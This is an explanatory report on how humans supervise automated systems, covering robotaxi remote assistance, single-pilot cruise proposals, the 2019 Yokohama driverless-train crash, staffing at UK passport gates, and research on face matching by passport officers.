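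Each time agents move on to a new request, they have to make sense of an unfamiliar street. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched short animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road and then tried to reconstruct the final scene. They placed the other cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An agent with a long queue who answers in five seconds may therefore not yet have a full picture of the traffic. Agents should need less time to establish whether a signal is dark than whether it is safe to merge.

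Some requests may not suit a pool at all, such as those for which Shi and colleagues want the assistant to monitor the vehicle continuously. If continuous monitoring raises the interaction time from 30 seconds to 2 minutes, the fan-out falls from 61 to 16, even with a neglect time of 30 minutes. A blackout or a flood could well create more of these cases just as the neglect time is falling.

Most fan-out experiments assign one person a fixed set of vehicles, so they cannot show how a whole pool of operators behaves when every car needs help at once, but a drill could. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and Smith recommended in a paper on robotaxi regulation that companies take part in simulated emergencies and plan for remote assistants and retrieval crews being overwhelmed. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations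 for catastrophic failures, she said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Backup agents would have to be ready within minutes, and they would need regular practice at a job they might do for only a few hours a year.

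## Fewer crew on airliners and trains

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft makers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. Uber made a similar saving when it removed the second operator from its test cars before the Tempe crash. Some urban railways run trains with no staff on board.

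### The case for one pilot in the cruise

The European aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to approve **extended minimum-crew operations**, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one could leave to rest during the cruise. EASA treats flying the whole trip with a single pilot as a separate concept for a later stage.

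Airlines add extra pilots to some long flights so that the crew can take turns resting, and the proposal aims to reduce how many extra pilots they need. Airbus has presented it as a benefit to crews, who could "better organise their presence in the cockpit". AviTrader also reports an argument that the Airbus A350, and potentially Boeing's 787 and 777X, would suit solo cruise because their safety equipment exceeds the certification minimum.

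On some flights, one pilot already flies while the other naps. This practice, called controlled rest, allows naps of up to 45 minutes on the flight deck. Hilditch et al. (2020) followed 44 pilots at a long-haul airline and found that they took such naps on 46% of 239 flights. The napping pilot stays within reach of the one flying, but under the proposal, the resting pilot would leave the flight deck and the other would be alone for two hours or more.

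### What the second pilot does

In a normal cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and each checks the other's decisions. EASA commissioned a study of what would happen without this cross-checking. In one of the study's simulator trials, a pilot flying alone during a passenger's medical emergency made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. Nobody corrected it until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together.

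Software can check some predictable tasks, but in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found no technology that could replace cross-checking in general. A lone pilot can recheck a decision, but may well make the same mistake again. A second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, because teams in experiments on automation bias also followed a machine's wrong advice.

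The second pilot also notices if the first becomes incapacitated. An incapacitated pilot may collapse, or may only become confused and make odd inputs. A colleague can see sweating or a change in skin colour, and ask a question if something seems wrong. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Medical screening cannot replace the second pilot, because it cannot predict more than half of incapacitations.

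In an emergency, two pilots can share the work. If a pilot smells burning but cannot find the source, the usual procedure is to isolate part of the electrical or air-conditioning system, see whether the smoke changes, and try another part if it doesn't. The pilot may have to do this in an oxygen mask and goggles. Meanwhile, somebody has to watch the flight path, talk to air traffic control and choose an airport.

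Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. Rutten and colleagues could not establish that a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

### What the European study found

For the study, researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre examined whether solo cruise could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed European pilots about incapacitation. They also ran two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up. The other, which Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) describe in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, used an A350 simulator in Munich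 to test normal flight and system failures. The researchers then compared how one pilot and two would cope in about two dozen situations, from routine air traffic control calls to a hijacking.

Solo pilots in the A320 experiment had a manageable workload but were bored throughout. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A solo pilot must keep watch continuously with very little to do, and nobody in the next seat would notice them nodding off. Fatigue is a stronger objection to the proposal than workload, because automation that makes the cruise easier could also make it harder to stay awake.

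A pilot woken from rest has to contend with **sleep inertia**, a grogginess that earlier research suggests can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. Existing guidance on controlled rest sets a 20-minute recovery period before a pilot takes control again. In the A350 trials, most participants found it hard to follow a fixed recovery period, and several called it unrealistic. A captain is unlikely to sit idle for 35 minutes while a less experienced colleague handles an emergency. Letting pilots decide when they are ready is not a good alternative, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

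In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, so the experiment did not find that sleep inertia harmed their performance. However, few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test a fire that wakes the resting pilot. Crews also said it was difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because the returning pilot had gone so long without following the flight.

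Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of pilot incapacitation. Eye-tracking cameras may struggle with sunglasses or poor light. Software that detects illogical inputs is of little use during cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods. Pilots could be required to press a button at intervals, as some train drivers are, but a confused pilot might still press it.

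Cabin crew could check on the pilot instead. If they checked every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as in the 1971 simulation. They might also miss subtle confusion in the pilot, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Toilet breaks were also a problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, but the solo segments in the experiments were designed to last two and a half hours, including the time for the other pilot to wake up and be briefed. A pilot who cannot wait would have to hand over to a colleague who may still be groggy.

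### Equivalent safety and the dispute over it

The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA agreed, but only for current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research. The finding does not show how much more dangerous solo cruise would be, or that better equipment could never make it safe. The researchers could not judge how well some planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them details. But it is reasonable to expect the companies proposing the change to provide the evidence, because passengers would bear the risk.

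The study also weakens the economic case. Rutten and colleagues assumed that the legal limits on pilots' flying hours would stay the same, so they expected no savings to offset the cost of new equipment and training. Airlines might still benefit if regulators relaxed those limits, but the researchers found no sign that regulators planned to.

Pilots' associations go further than the study. The international federation IFALPA told the 42nd Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that automation should support two pilots and cannot make up for the absence of one. It doubts that the new risks could ever become tolerable. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, welcomed the finding as a sign that the idea had stalled for now. The associations have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers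 do in selling aircraft. The study supports the associations' main safety concerns, but gives less support to IFALPA's doubt that any future technology could address them.

In January 2025, EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, it said it would concentrate on developing a "Smart Cockpit" for two-pilot flights, with tools to reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. It would consider smaller crews only if that technology proved beneficial in normal service. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to stay at the research stage for some years as a result.

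Two-pilot flights are a good place to test a system that detects pilot incapacitation, because the second pilot is there if it fails. Airlines would probably soon find out how often it raises false alarms. Learning how often it misses a real incapacitation would take much longer, because incapacitations are rare.

### How driverless trains manage without a driver

Unlike an airliner, a train in trouble can usually stop and wait. Stopping is also safer for a driverless metro than for a robotaxi, because the metro normally has its track to itself. Fences or raised structures keep out cars and pedestrians, and gates along the platform edge open only when a train is in position.

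The signalling system keeps trains apart. **Interlocking** prevents it from giving a train a route that conflicts with another train's route or with the position of the points. Automatic train control sets a speed limit for each stretch of track, based on the train ahead, and brakes any train that exceeds it. Control-room staff don't have to judge distances or steer around anything, so a line can have a high fan-out, with many trains per staff member.

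The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, has run without crew since 1994. It opened in 1989 with drivers and began automatic running with crew aboard in 1992. Its rubber-tyred trains run on 10.8 km of double track. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes a control room with three dispatchers. One looks after equipment such as the power supply, and the other two monitor every train and station. They have platform cameras, a display of train positions and a board that shows faults, and they can stop one train or all of them.

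The line had a good record before 2019. Its operator said it had never had an accident of this kind (SoraNews24, 2019). Udayavani's *Fourteen injured after Japan driverless train goes wrong way* (2019) cited local media as saying that the injuries were the first in an automated-train accident in 30 years. Calculating an accident rate would also require figures for passengers or distance travelled.

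### The wrong-way train in Yokohama

On the evening of 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers left Shin-Sugita, a station at the end of the line, in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 people, 12 of them seriously.

The fault began with two wires that controlled which way the motors turned. One carried current for outbound trips and the other for inbound trips.

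1. When the manufacturer built the train in 2013, workers probably left a bundle of wires touching the rough edge of a steel plate. Vibration gradually wore through the insulation of the outbound wire, which broke during the 7:15 p.m. outbound trip.
2. The motor controllers kept the last direction in memory when neither wire was live, so the train carried on to the far end of the line as normal.
3. The inbound wire still worked, and the train returned to Shin-Sugita.
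4. The control system ordered the train to go outbound again. Neither wire was live, so the controllers kept the inbound setting.
5. The command to apply power came through a separate cable, and the train accelerated towards the buffer.

The train started moving at 8:14:57 p.m. About eight seconds later, after travelling 24.5 metres, it hit the buffer at 25 km/h. The buffer was designed for impacts of up to 10 km/h.

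Several safeguards could have prevented the crash, but none of them worked in these conditions.

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the train |
|---|---|
| Direction check before departure | It used the signal that selected the driving cab, which was correctly set to outbound |
| Reverse-running detector | It needed a live direction wire to know which way was backwards |
| Automatic speed control | The limit was 40 km/h; the active antenna would reach the stricter end-of-track zone only 86 mm beyond the buffer |
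| Circuit breaker | The short circuit was probably too brief to trip it |

The original design based the direction check on the wires that controlled the motors. The operator and the vehicle manufacturer changed this because trains sometimes have to move back slightly to line up with the platform gates, and this movement would have made the signals disagree. The revised check could pass even when the motors were set the wrong way. Japan's six other operators of driverless lines compared several sources, including the direction registered by the motor controllers, and did not let a train move if the sources disagreed.

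The dispatchers had no realistic chance of preventing the crash. They received no alarm before departure, and the control system showed the train as correctly set to go outbound. The platform cameras could have shown it moving the wrong way, but only for eight seconds, while two people were watching the whole line. If the train could brake about as hard as it accelerated, somebody would have had to apply the brakes within about six seconds to stop it short of the buffer. The dispatchers learned of the problem when their display showed that the emergency brake was on, which the collision had triggered. Hiring more dispatchers would hardly have helped unless one of them watched every departure, ready to stop the train.

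A driver in the outbound cab would have had a better chance of catching the fault, because they would have felt the train move backwards. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that crews are expected to catch this kind of fault on staffed trains, whereas a driverless system has to detect it automatically. The companies involved did not agree on which equipment was meant to detect it. The vehicle manufacturer regarded the reverse-running detector as an important protection against collisions, but the detector's manufacturer considered it a secondary function that relied on receiving a correct direction signal.

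They also disagreed about who was responsible for the design as a whole. The railway thought the vehicle manufacturer was, while the manufacturer held the equipment suppliers responsible for the safety of their own devices. The companies held more than 60 design meetings but did not study what would happen if a direction wire broke.

The train's event recorder had logged the loss of the outbound signal more than half an hour before the crash. If this had triggered an alarm in the control room, a dispatcher would have had time to hold the train at a station.

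## The officers behind Britain's passport gates

Officers at Britain's passport gates work in the same hall as the machines, unlike the dispatchers in Yokohama, who watched a whole railway line from a control room. Border Force, the part of the Home Office that checks people arriving in the country, has written rules about what each officer should check and for how long. Inspectors examined the gates in 2020–21 and again in 2023, and both times found that practice often departed from the rules.

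### What the gate checks and what it leaves to officers

*An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) describes what happens when a traveller places a passport on the reader. The gate reads the details page and the chip, and runs security checks on the document. It photographs the traveller, checks for attempts to trick the camera, and compares the live picture with the one on the chip. It also searches government watchlists. The gate opens if the traveller passes every test.

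Anyone who fails a test goes to an officer. Many of the reasons for failing have nothing to do with impersonation. The government's web page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* (2026) lists damaged chips, lapsed digital permissions, gate faults and wrongly inserted passports. At the time of the first inspection, the Home Office seems to have aimed to refer fewer than 8% of passengers.

The **roving officer** stands ahead of the gates and watches the queue. Border Force created the role in 2015, while testing whether accompanied children aged 12 to 17 could use the gates. The officer looks for children and adults who may be at risk of trafficking, asks a few questions, and sends anyone who still causes concern to a desk. Border Force later widened the job to include customs offences, immigration abuse and counter-terrorism. Neal quotes an officer who thought the broader role was a good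 idea only with more staff.

The **monitoring officer** watches live video of up to ten gates. The main tasks are to make sure that one person enters at a time, respond to watchlist matches and report technical faults. Border Force raised the limit from five gates to ten in 2017, after automating many of the officer's decisions to reduce the work at each gate. Comparing each traveller's face with the passport photograph is not one of the main tasks, so an officer who does the job as Border Force describes it could still miss an impostor whom the gate accepts.

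Ports with five gates or fewer need no roving officer. There, the monitoring officer watches continuously and also responds to an on-screen prompt to approve each child. The officer is supposed to check that a responsible adult is with the child, for instance by comparing surnames. Neal doubted that this was realistic, because monitoring officers were rarely close enough to speak to passengers and could not always see the gates directly.

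The **referrals officer** examines the people the gates reject. Border Force tells these officers to assume that anyone rejected may be an impostor, since failed face comparisons account for up to 75% of rejections. They can question the traveller and use a camera at the desk to compare the face with the passport again.

The officers also depend on airport staff called hosts, who direct people to the right queue and show them how to use the gates. Border Force staff told inspectors that hosts cut referrals by half. Heathrow withdrew its hosts at the end of August 2020 to save money, and several passengers carrying babies then got into the gates. Border Force shut the gates in Terminal 2 for two days, until the airport put more staff in the hall.

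### What the inspectors could see

David Neal signed both reports, but he became chief inspector only after the first inspection had ended. The pandemic kept the first inspection's team away from the airports, apart from a brief visit to Heathrow. The inspectors read records and guidance, and interviewed staff from five airports by video. Such interviews can mislead, as when one officer said the gates were out of action about 30% of the time, while central records regularly showed availability above 99%.

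For the re-inspection, inspectors watched the gates at Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted in May 2023, on one day at each airport. They also spoke to officers, managers and airport operators. They did not set out to compare the airports, and they visited during term time, when fewer children travel. Officers knew the inspectors were there, so they were probably following the rules at least as closely as usual.

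Neither inspection measured how many impostors got through. Neal concluded in 2023 that protection of the border was "neither effective nor efficient". His team's visits are good evidence that staffing did not follow the rules at three busy airports, but they cannot show how much this weakened security.

The Home Office gave inspectors no document showing how often the gates accepted impostors at the current setting. It did list 60 "control breaches" since 2018, in which a gate let someone through in error, usually because of a malfunction. But the list includes only breaches that somebody noticed, and an impostor whose face matches the passport photo well enough looks like any other passenger.

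### Too long at the screen

Border Force recommends that monitoring officers process passengers for no more than 30 minutes without a break, but allows up to an hour for operational reasons. The shorter limit follows a guideline from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. Officers told inspectors in 2020–21 that they rarely kept to either limit, and that stints of two or three hours were not uncommon. One officer was happy with three or four hours and still felt effective, while another found it hard to concentrate after two. An officer's feeling of being effective is weak evidence that long stints are safe, because officers may never find out what they have missed.

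The Home Office accepted Neal's recommendation to enforce the one-hour limit, reissued the instructions to managers and considered the matter closed. In May 2023, officers at all three airports told the ICIBI that they regularly worked at the screen for longer than an hour. At Stansted, inspectors saw monitoring officers stay at the screen for an hour and 45 minutes, and officers said managers rostered them for 90 minutes on average. An officer at Luton had been on duty for almost two hours.

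Frontex allows longer stints when passengers arrive at a moderate rate or there are natural pauses between flights. But officers at Luton worked longer because the airport was so busy that the person due to relieve them often had to do something else. Long stints therefore coincided with a fast flow of passengers, and people in vigilance experiments missed more signals under each of these conditions.

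Monitoring officers at Stansted also had to log faults and try to restart the system when the gates broke down, although Border Force's procedures state that the monitoring officer is not a "machine minder". The gates broke down four times in two hours, and one fault put a bank of five out of action for about 15 minutes.

The layout of the hall also made a difference. At Heathrow, officers could see the gates and the queue directly as well as on screen. At Luton, officers at the monitoring desks had a clear view of ten gates, but the other five stood at a right angle to the desks and were out of sight. Officers could follow those five only on video, so they couldn't check directly for anything the cameras had missed.

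### One roving officer for 30 gates

Border Force recommends at least two roving officers at larger sets of gates, but inspectors saw only one at each airport. At Stansted, one officer covered 30 open gates while the queue extended beyond its designated area. The ICIBI concluded that none of the airports was following the recommendation. This is clear for Stansted and for Luton, which had 15 gates, but less clear for Heathrow Terminal 4. The guidance for roving officers refers to "more than ten" gates, and the terminal had exactly ten in February 2021.

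Managers at Stansted said the hall could become so crowded that their risk assessment required a roving officer with advanced personal safety training. They did not always have one, and sometimes the gates ran with no roving officer at all. Stansted had recorded this problem on its risk register for three months in a row. At Heathrow and Luton, more than half of the roving officers whom inspectors saw were seasonal staff, who lacked that level of training.

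Luton introduced a rule on 1 May 2023 that a roving officer must be present whenever the gates were open. Two days later, inspectors looked at the paper roster that was supposed to ensure this. Staff routinely left it blank or wrote one name at the top with an arrow down the page, and the inspectors saw no manager check it.

Even when a roving officer was present, other tasks distracted them. Officers at Luton opened barriers for airline crew, explained how to use the gates and redirected people who were not eligible. Border Force had installed a podium to help officers concentrate on safeguarding, but it stood at a bottleneck where crowds surrounded them.

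A roving officer at Heathrow spoke to no passengers during 20 minutes of observation. When inspectors asked whether the job included identifying unaccompanied children, the officer replied that the monitoring officer would do that. At a terminal of that size, the roving officer is mainly responsible for the task. If each officer relies on the other to check, a child can pass through without either of them asking a question.

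Other roving officers did the job well. One noticed that pages were missing from the passport of a traveller who was eligible for the gates, and sent the traveller to a forgery specialist. Officers in Glasgow had taken a more drastic approach before the first inspection. They told inspectors that they had identified potential victims of modern slavery by closing the gates and examining everyone on certain high-risk flights.

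### Old records at the referrals desk

After Brexit, European Union citizens living in Britain had to apply for a new immigration status. People with this status can use the gates, but the gates could reject someone whose earlier application had failed if the Home Office's systems still held that application.

Officers had to question each of these people and often detained them briefly while making enquiries. Luton often needed up to four referrals officers, and Stansted had six on duty during the inspection. Managers at Stansted said that casework had increased by 400% since Brexit and that most of it began at the gates. Staff at both airports expected far fewer referrals if the Home Office deleted old entries promptly.

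These cases make impostors harder for the officer to find, even if the gate catches just as many. In the invented example earlier, the gate rejected 108 people, of whom 8 were impostors. If outdated records add 300 genuine travellers, the officer sees 408 people, and the share who are impostors falls from about one in 14 to one in 51. Impostors are easier to miss when they are rarer, and a longer queue leaves the officer less time to check each person.

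Under Border Force's procedures, referrals officers should "actively consider" using the face-comparison camera at their desk, but inspectors did not see anyone use it at any of the three airports. The ICIBI suggested this might be because so many referrals came from bad records instead of failed face comparisons. But a traveller with an outdated record can still be an impostor whose face the gate wrongly accepted, and a second comparison might catch the mistake. During the first inspection, officers said they used the equipment regularly. Either practice had changed, the interviews had made its use seem more common than it was, or the visits were too short for inspectors to see it in use.

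### Missing radios and a stuck door

Most of the officers whom inspectors watched could not contact each other quickly. At Heathrow, they shouted or waved across the hall. At Stansted, three monitoring officers shared one radio. At Luton, the monitoring and roving officers had radios, and inspectors thought they worked better together as a result. The ICIBI's findings conflict on whether the referrals officers there also had radios.

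In one case at Heathrow, a referrals officer had to leave the desk to deal with an alert about a passenger. The officer had no radio or desk telephone and did not tell the duty manager. A monitoring officer called for help on his mobile phone, and a manager arrived eight minutes later and asked whether somebody had called. At Stansted, referrals officers left their desks to knock on the managers' window, sometimes without closing the barrier behind them.

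In another incident, apparently also at Stansted, a gate's exit doors stuck open, so a passenger could have walked through without any checks. An officer noticed immediately, left the monitoring station and stopped a passenger. The officer then asked a colleague at the screens whether the system had correctly cleared the last person to leave that gate. It had, and the passenger went on.

Border Force guidance advises monitoring officers not to leave their station, because nobody may be watching the other gates while they are away. The inspectors credited the officer who left with preventing a possible breach. Leaving was less risky because other monitoring officers were on duty, which would not be true at a small port with one person at the screen. If all the officers had radios, the monitoring officer could stay at the screen and ask a colleague on the floor to stop the passenger.

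### Losing the reasons for rejection

Until 2021, managers at all three airports received much more detail about why the gates rejected people. They got figures for each gate and a breakdown of referrals showing how many passengers were too young or had an ineligible nationality, how many failed the face comparison, and how many had unreadable documents or used the gate incorrectly. Managers could use this information to spot a faulty gate or ask the airport for more hosts.

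The Home Office then moved the gates to a new watchlist system called Border Crossing. After that, local teams got a weekly report with little more than the number of passengers and referrals. The system still showed referrals officers a code explaining each referral, but it did not record the codes in a form that managers could analyse. If referrals doubled, a manager could not tell from the report whether the cause was a bad camera, a run of old immigration records or more impostors.

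Border Force also lacked the data to judge the roving officers. At the time of the first inspection, it kept central records of potential victims of modern slavery but not of other vulnerable people, and it did not record whether officers had found them at the gates or at the ordinary desks. The Home Office agreed to build a better system and expected to introduce it during 2022. In May 2023, the system was still not ready, and the Home Office hoped to have it ready that October.

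### What the Home Office promised

The Home Office accepted seven of Neal's 15 recommendations in its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates (accessible version)* (2022). Besides the limit on screen duty, it agreed to improve records of safeguarding stops, complaints and gate faults. It also agreed to explain the risks posed by visitors from seven countries that had gained access to the gates in 2019, evaluate the effects of that expansion, and plan how to measure illegal working and exploitation after Brexit.

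They partially accepted seven others, on two kinds of training, staff guidance, queue measurement, equality assessments, and the contracts and duties of hosts. They rejected only the recommendation to have enough staff for two roving officers when more than ten gates were open. Their guidance already recommended two, but they wanted local managers to decide.

The Home Office (2024) then responded to the six recommendations from the re-inspection.

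| Recommendation | Reply | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Train all gate officers to recognise vulnerable people and suspicious behaviour | Accepted | Train more staff and add a new module by 31 March 2024 |
| Keep roving officers well positioned and focused | Accepted and implemented | Continue managers' checks and spot checks |
| Enforce the one-hour limit and the use of two roving officers | Accepted | Local managers to improve compliance by 31 March 2024 |
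| Improve arrival halls with airport operators | Accepted | Continue talks, including on larger gate areas at some sites, by 31 March 2024 |
| Give every gate officer a radio | Partially accepted | Review needs, then decide site by site, by 31 March 2024 |
| Give local teams better data | Accepted and implemented | Provide reports on each gate from live data |

The Home Office accepted the use of two roving officers, which it had rejected two years earlier. But its promise on both staffing rules was subject to the need to "maintain business delivery", and officers had broken the rules partly because of pressure to keep passengers moving. The new data reports on daily, weekly and monthly trends at each gate were a more concrete improvement, although the Home Office did not specify whether they would again show why passengers had failed.

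The outdated records took longer to deal with. In October 2025, Border Force issued instructions for removing them, according to *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (Tuckett, 2026). Staff still complained to inspectors about unnecessary stops, which suggested that few of them knew about the process.

### Younger children and gates without passports

While the Home Office was working on these problems, it let more people use the gates. It admitted accompanied children aged 10 and 11 in July 2023, two months after the re-inspection, and those aged 8 and 9 in July 2026, if they were at least 120 cm tall. The Home Office's *More children eligible for eGates in boost for families this summer* (2026) estimated that the latest change would make 1.5 million more children eligible over the following year. The head of Border Force expected the change to free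 officers to focus on people who pose a threat. However, these children would previously have met an officer at a desk. Roving officers and, at small ports, monitoring officers must now do more of the checks on who is travelling with them.

In October 2026, the Home Office began converting the gates so that most passengers do not have to present a passport. The gate photographs the traveller and compares the picture with records the government already holds. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE-UK travel* (2026), the change began with British citizens at East Midlands Airport, and officers will continue to monitor the gates. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects the existing gates at 13 airports to have the technology by early 2027 (*Contactless EGates*, 2026).

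The Home Office says the new process is up to 25% faster. If each gate handles a quarter more people an hour, an officer monitoring ten gates will have a quarter more passengers to watch at busy times. Roving officers may also see fewer passports, since travellers can leave them in their bags. An officer would have to ask for the passport to discover missing pages.

Tuckett's inspection, which ran from September 2025 to February 2026, dealt with refusals of entry and did not reassess the three gate roles, but its findings suggest that the pressures on officers persisted. Staff said that managers prioritised queues and sometimes pressed them to admit passengers they wanted to examine further. The workforce was shrinking, and Border Force had not decided which conversations officers would still need to have with passengers at a contactless border. Inspectors found that the Home Office had not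 considered the effect of asking passengers fewer questions, but the department replied that its analysis was under way.

The ICIBI's 2026–27 plan includes an inspection of how the migration and borders system treats children, but not another inspection of the gates.

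## How well officers match faces when an algorithm helps

Passport gates and the officers who handle their rejections can both accept an impostor as the passport's owner. Psychologists have measured how often people make this mistake and how an algorithm's answer changes their decisions.

### Similarity scores and thresholds

A gate's software makes a **one-to-one comparison** to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*.

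1. The software finds the face in each picture.
2. It turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face.
3. It calculates a **similarity score**, usually the cosine of the angle between the two templates.
4. It compares the score with a **threshold** set in advance, and declares a match if the score is high enough.

If a and b are the templates, the score is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

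which is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A score means little without its threshold. The research system that Mueller and colleagues used declared a match above 0.3, while another system needed 0.4.

The software can make two kinds of error. A **false match** treats two different people as the same person, which at a gate lets an impostor through. A **false non-match** rejects a genuine traveller. With the same software and cameras, an operator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

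The invented figures below illustrate the trade-off. Scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is 0.7 for genuine travellers, 0.1 for impostors using a random stranger's passport and 0.25 for impostors using a lookalike's. Each column shows the number of errors per 100,000 people of that type.

| Threshold | Genuine travellers rejected | Impostors with a stranger's passport accepted | Impostors with a lookalike's passport accepted |
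|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 135 | 135 | 6,681 |
| 0.5 | 2,275 | 3 | 621 |
| 0.6 | 15,866 | Fewer than 1 | 23 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 stops more than nine in ten of the lookalikes who got through at 0.4, but it also makes the gate reject 17 times as many genuine travellers. The table also shows that the false match rate depends on who the impostors are. Someone with a choice of passports will pick one whose photograph resembles them, so a rate measured on random strangers would make a gate look safer than it is.

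### Test results and airport conditions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of one-to-one face comparison that covers more than 350 algorithms from developers around the world. It usually sets each algorithm's threshold so that one in a million comparisons of different people produces a false match, then measures how often the algorithm rejects two pictures of the same person. ROC (2025), a company that sells face recognition, says that one part of the test compares visa photographs with pictures taken at the border, and another compares new border pictures with earlier ones.

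Biometric Update reports in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* that an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th at comparing border pictures in a 2026 edition of the NIST test. It wrongly rejected about 1.1% of genuine pairs (a false non-match rate of 0.0108). In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists puts error rates in good conditions between one in several hundred attempts and one in 1,000, and says they have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations.

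NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) included some of the difficulty of a real border check, since one comparison paired a high-quality application photograph with a poorer picture from a border crossing. But the test uses stored pictures, while a gate has to photograph a traveller who may be moving, wearing a hat or looking the wrong way. An airport may also use a different threshold from NIST's, so a gate's false match rate may not be one in a million.

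Projections for real gates were much less favourable. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports that Frontex expected gates to accept 0.1% of impostors and reject 5% to 10% of genuine travellers. It also cites reports that gates in use rejected large numbers of genuine travellers and sometimes accepted a man as a woman. Algorithms have improved greatly since then, so today's gates are probably better, but nobody outside the border agencies can say by how much without published results from the gates.

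FAS reports that face recognition consistently makes more errors on women than on men and on Black people than on white people, and that many systems do worse on East Asian people. A gate's average error rate can therefore hide that it sends some groups to the referrals desk more often, or lets through more impostors from those groups.

### Thirty passport officers in Sydney

If the software can't reliably determine whether a traveller matches the passport photo, the gate sends the traveller to an officer, on the assumption that the officer can. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested this assumption at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day.

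Thirty-four students acted as passport applicants. Each student walked up to an officer's desk and handed over a card with a code number. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop displayed a photograph of either that student or another student who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph was valid. The students did not know whose photograph would appear, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer.

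The 30 officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The test was easier than real work in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each false photograph from a group of 17 students of the same sex, so many of the lookalikes weren't very alike. But it was also harder in some ways, because the officers had small pictures and little time, and couldn't ask questions or examine the passport as they can at work.

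Length of service did not predict officers' accuracy in the live test, although officers in the wider study had done the job for more than eight years on average, and some for over 20. With only 27 officers in that analysis, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but they found no link in two further tests either. One explanation is that officers rarely find out whether they were right. They get no more feedback after accepting an impostor than after accepting the passport's owner.

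Nearly all the officers had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature, but the course does not seem to have helped much. On a standard test with 40 pairs of photographs, the officers scored 79.2% and the general population scored 81.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Two years after the live test, the researchers asked officers and students to compare new photographs of the same people with older ones. This time both groups made more errors on genuine pairs than on false ones. Together they recognised 70.9% of the genuine pairs and correctly rejected 89.4% of the false ones, probably because people come to look less like their old photographs without looking more like somebody else. The officers took much longer than the students and did better only on genuine pairs that included an official identity photograph.

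Accuracy varied far more between individual officers than between the groups. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. Officers who did well on the 40-pair test were also better at catching false photographs in the live test. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff who are good at matching faces, which would take effect sooner than waiting for staff to gain experience that may not help.

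Later studies also mostly suggest that experience does little to improve face matching, with one partial exception. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Wirth and Carbon in which German passport officers did better than novices, although those who had served longer did worse. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists of possible matches a day did no better than untrained students and made errors on about half of the lists. This task was harder than checking one traveller against one passport because the software had filled each list with faces that resembled the applicant's.

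### Why rare impostors are easier to miss

About half of the photographs in the Sydney live test were fraudulent, but at an airport nearly all travellers use their own passports. People are worse at finding things they rarely encounter. Wolfe and colleagues described this **low-prevalence effect** in 2005 in experiments modelled on baggage search.

Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found the same effect with faces. Mueller and colleagues report that participants in that study missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only one pair in ten was. Other researchers have since found it in professional groups.

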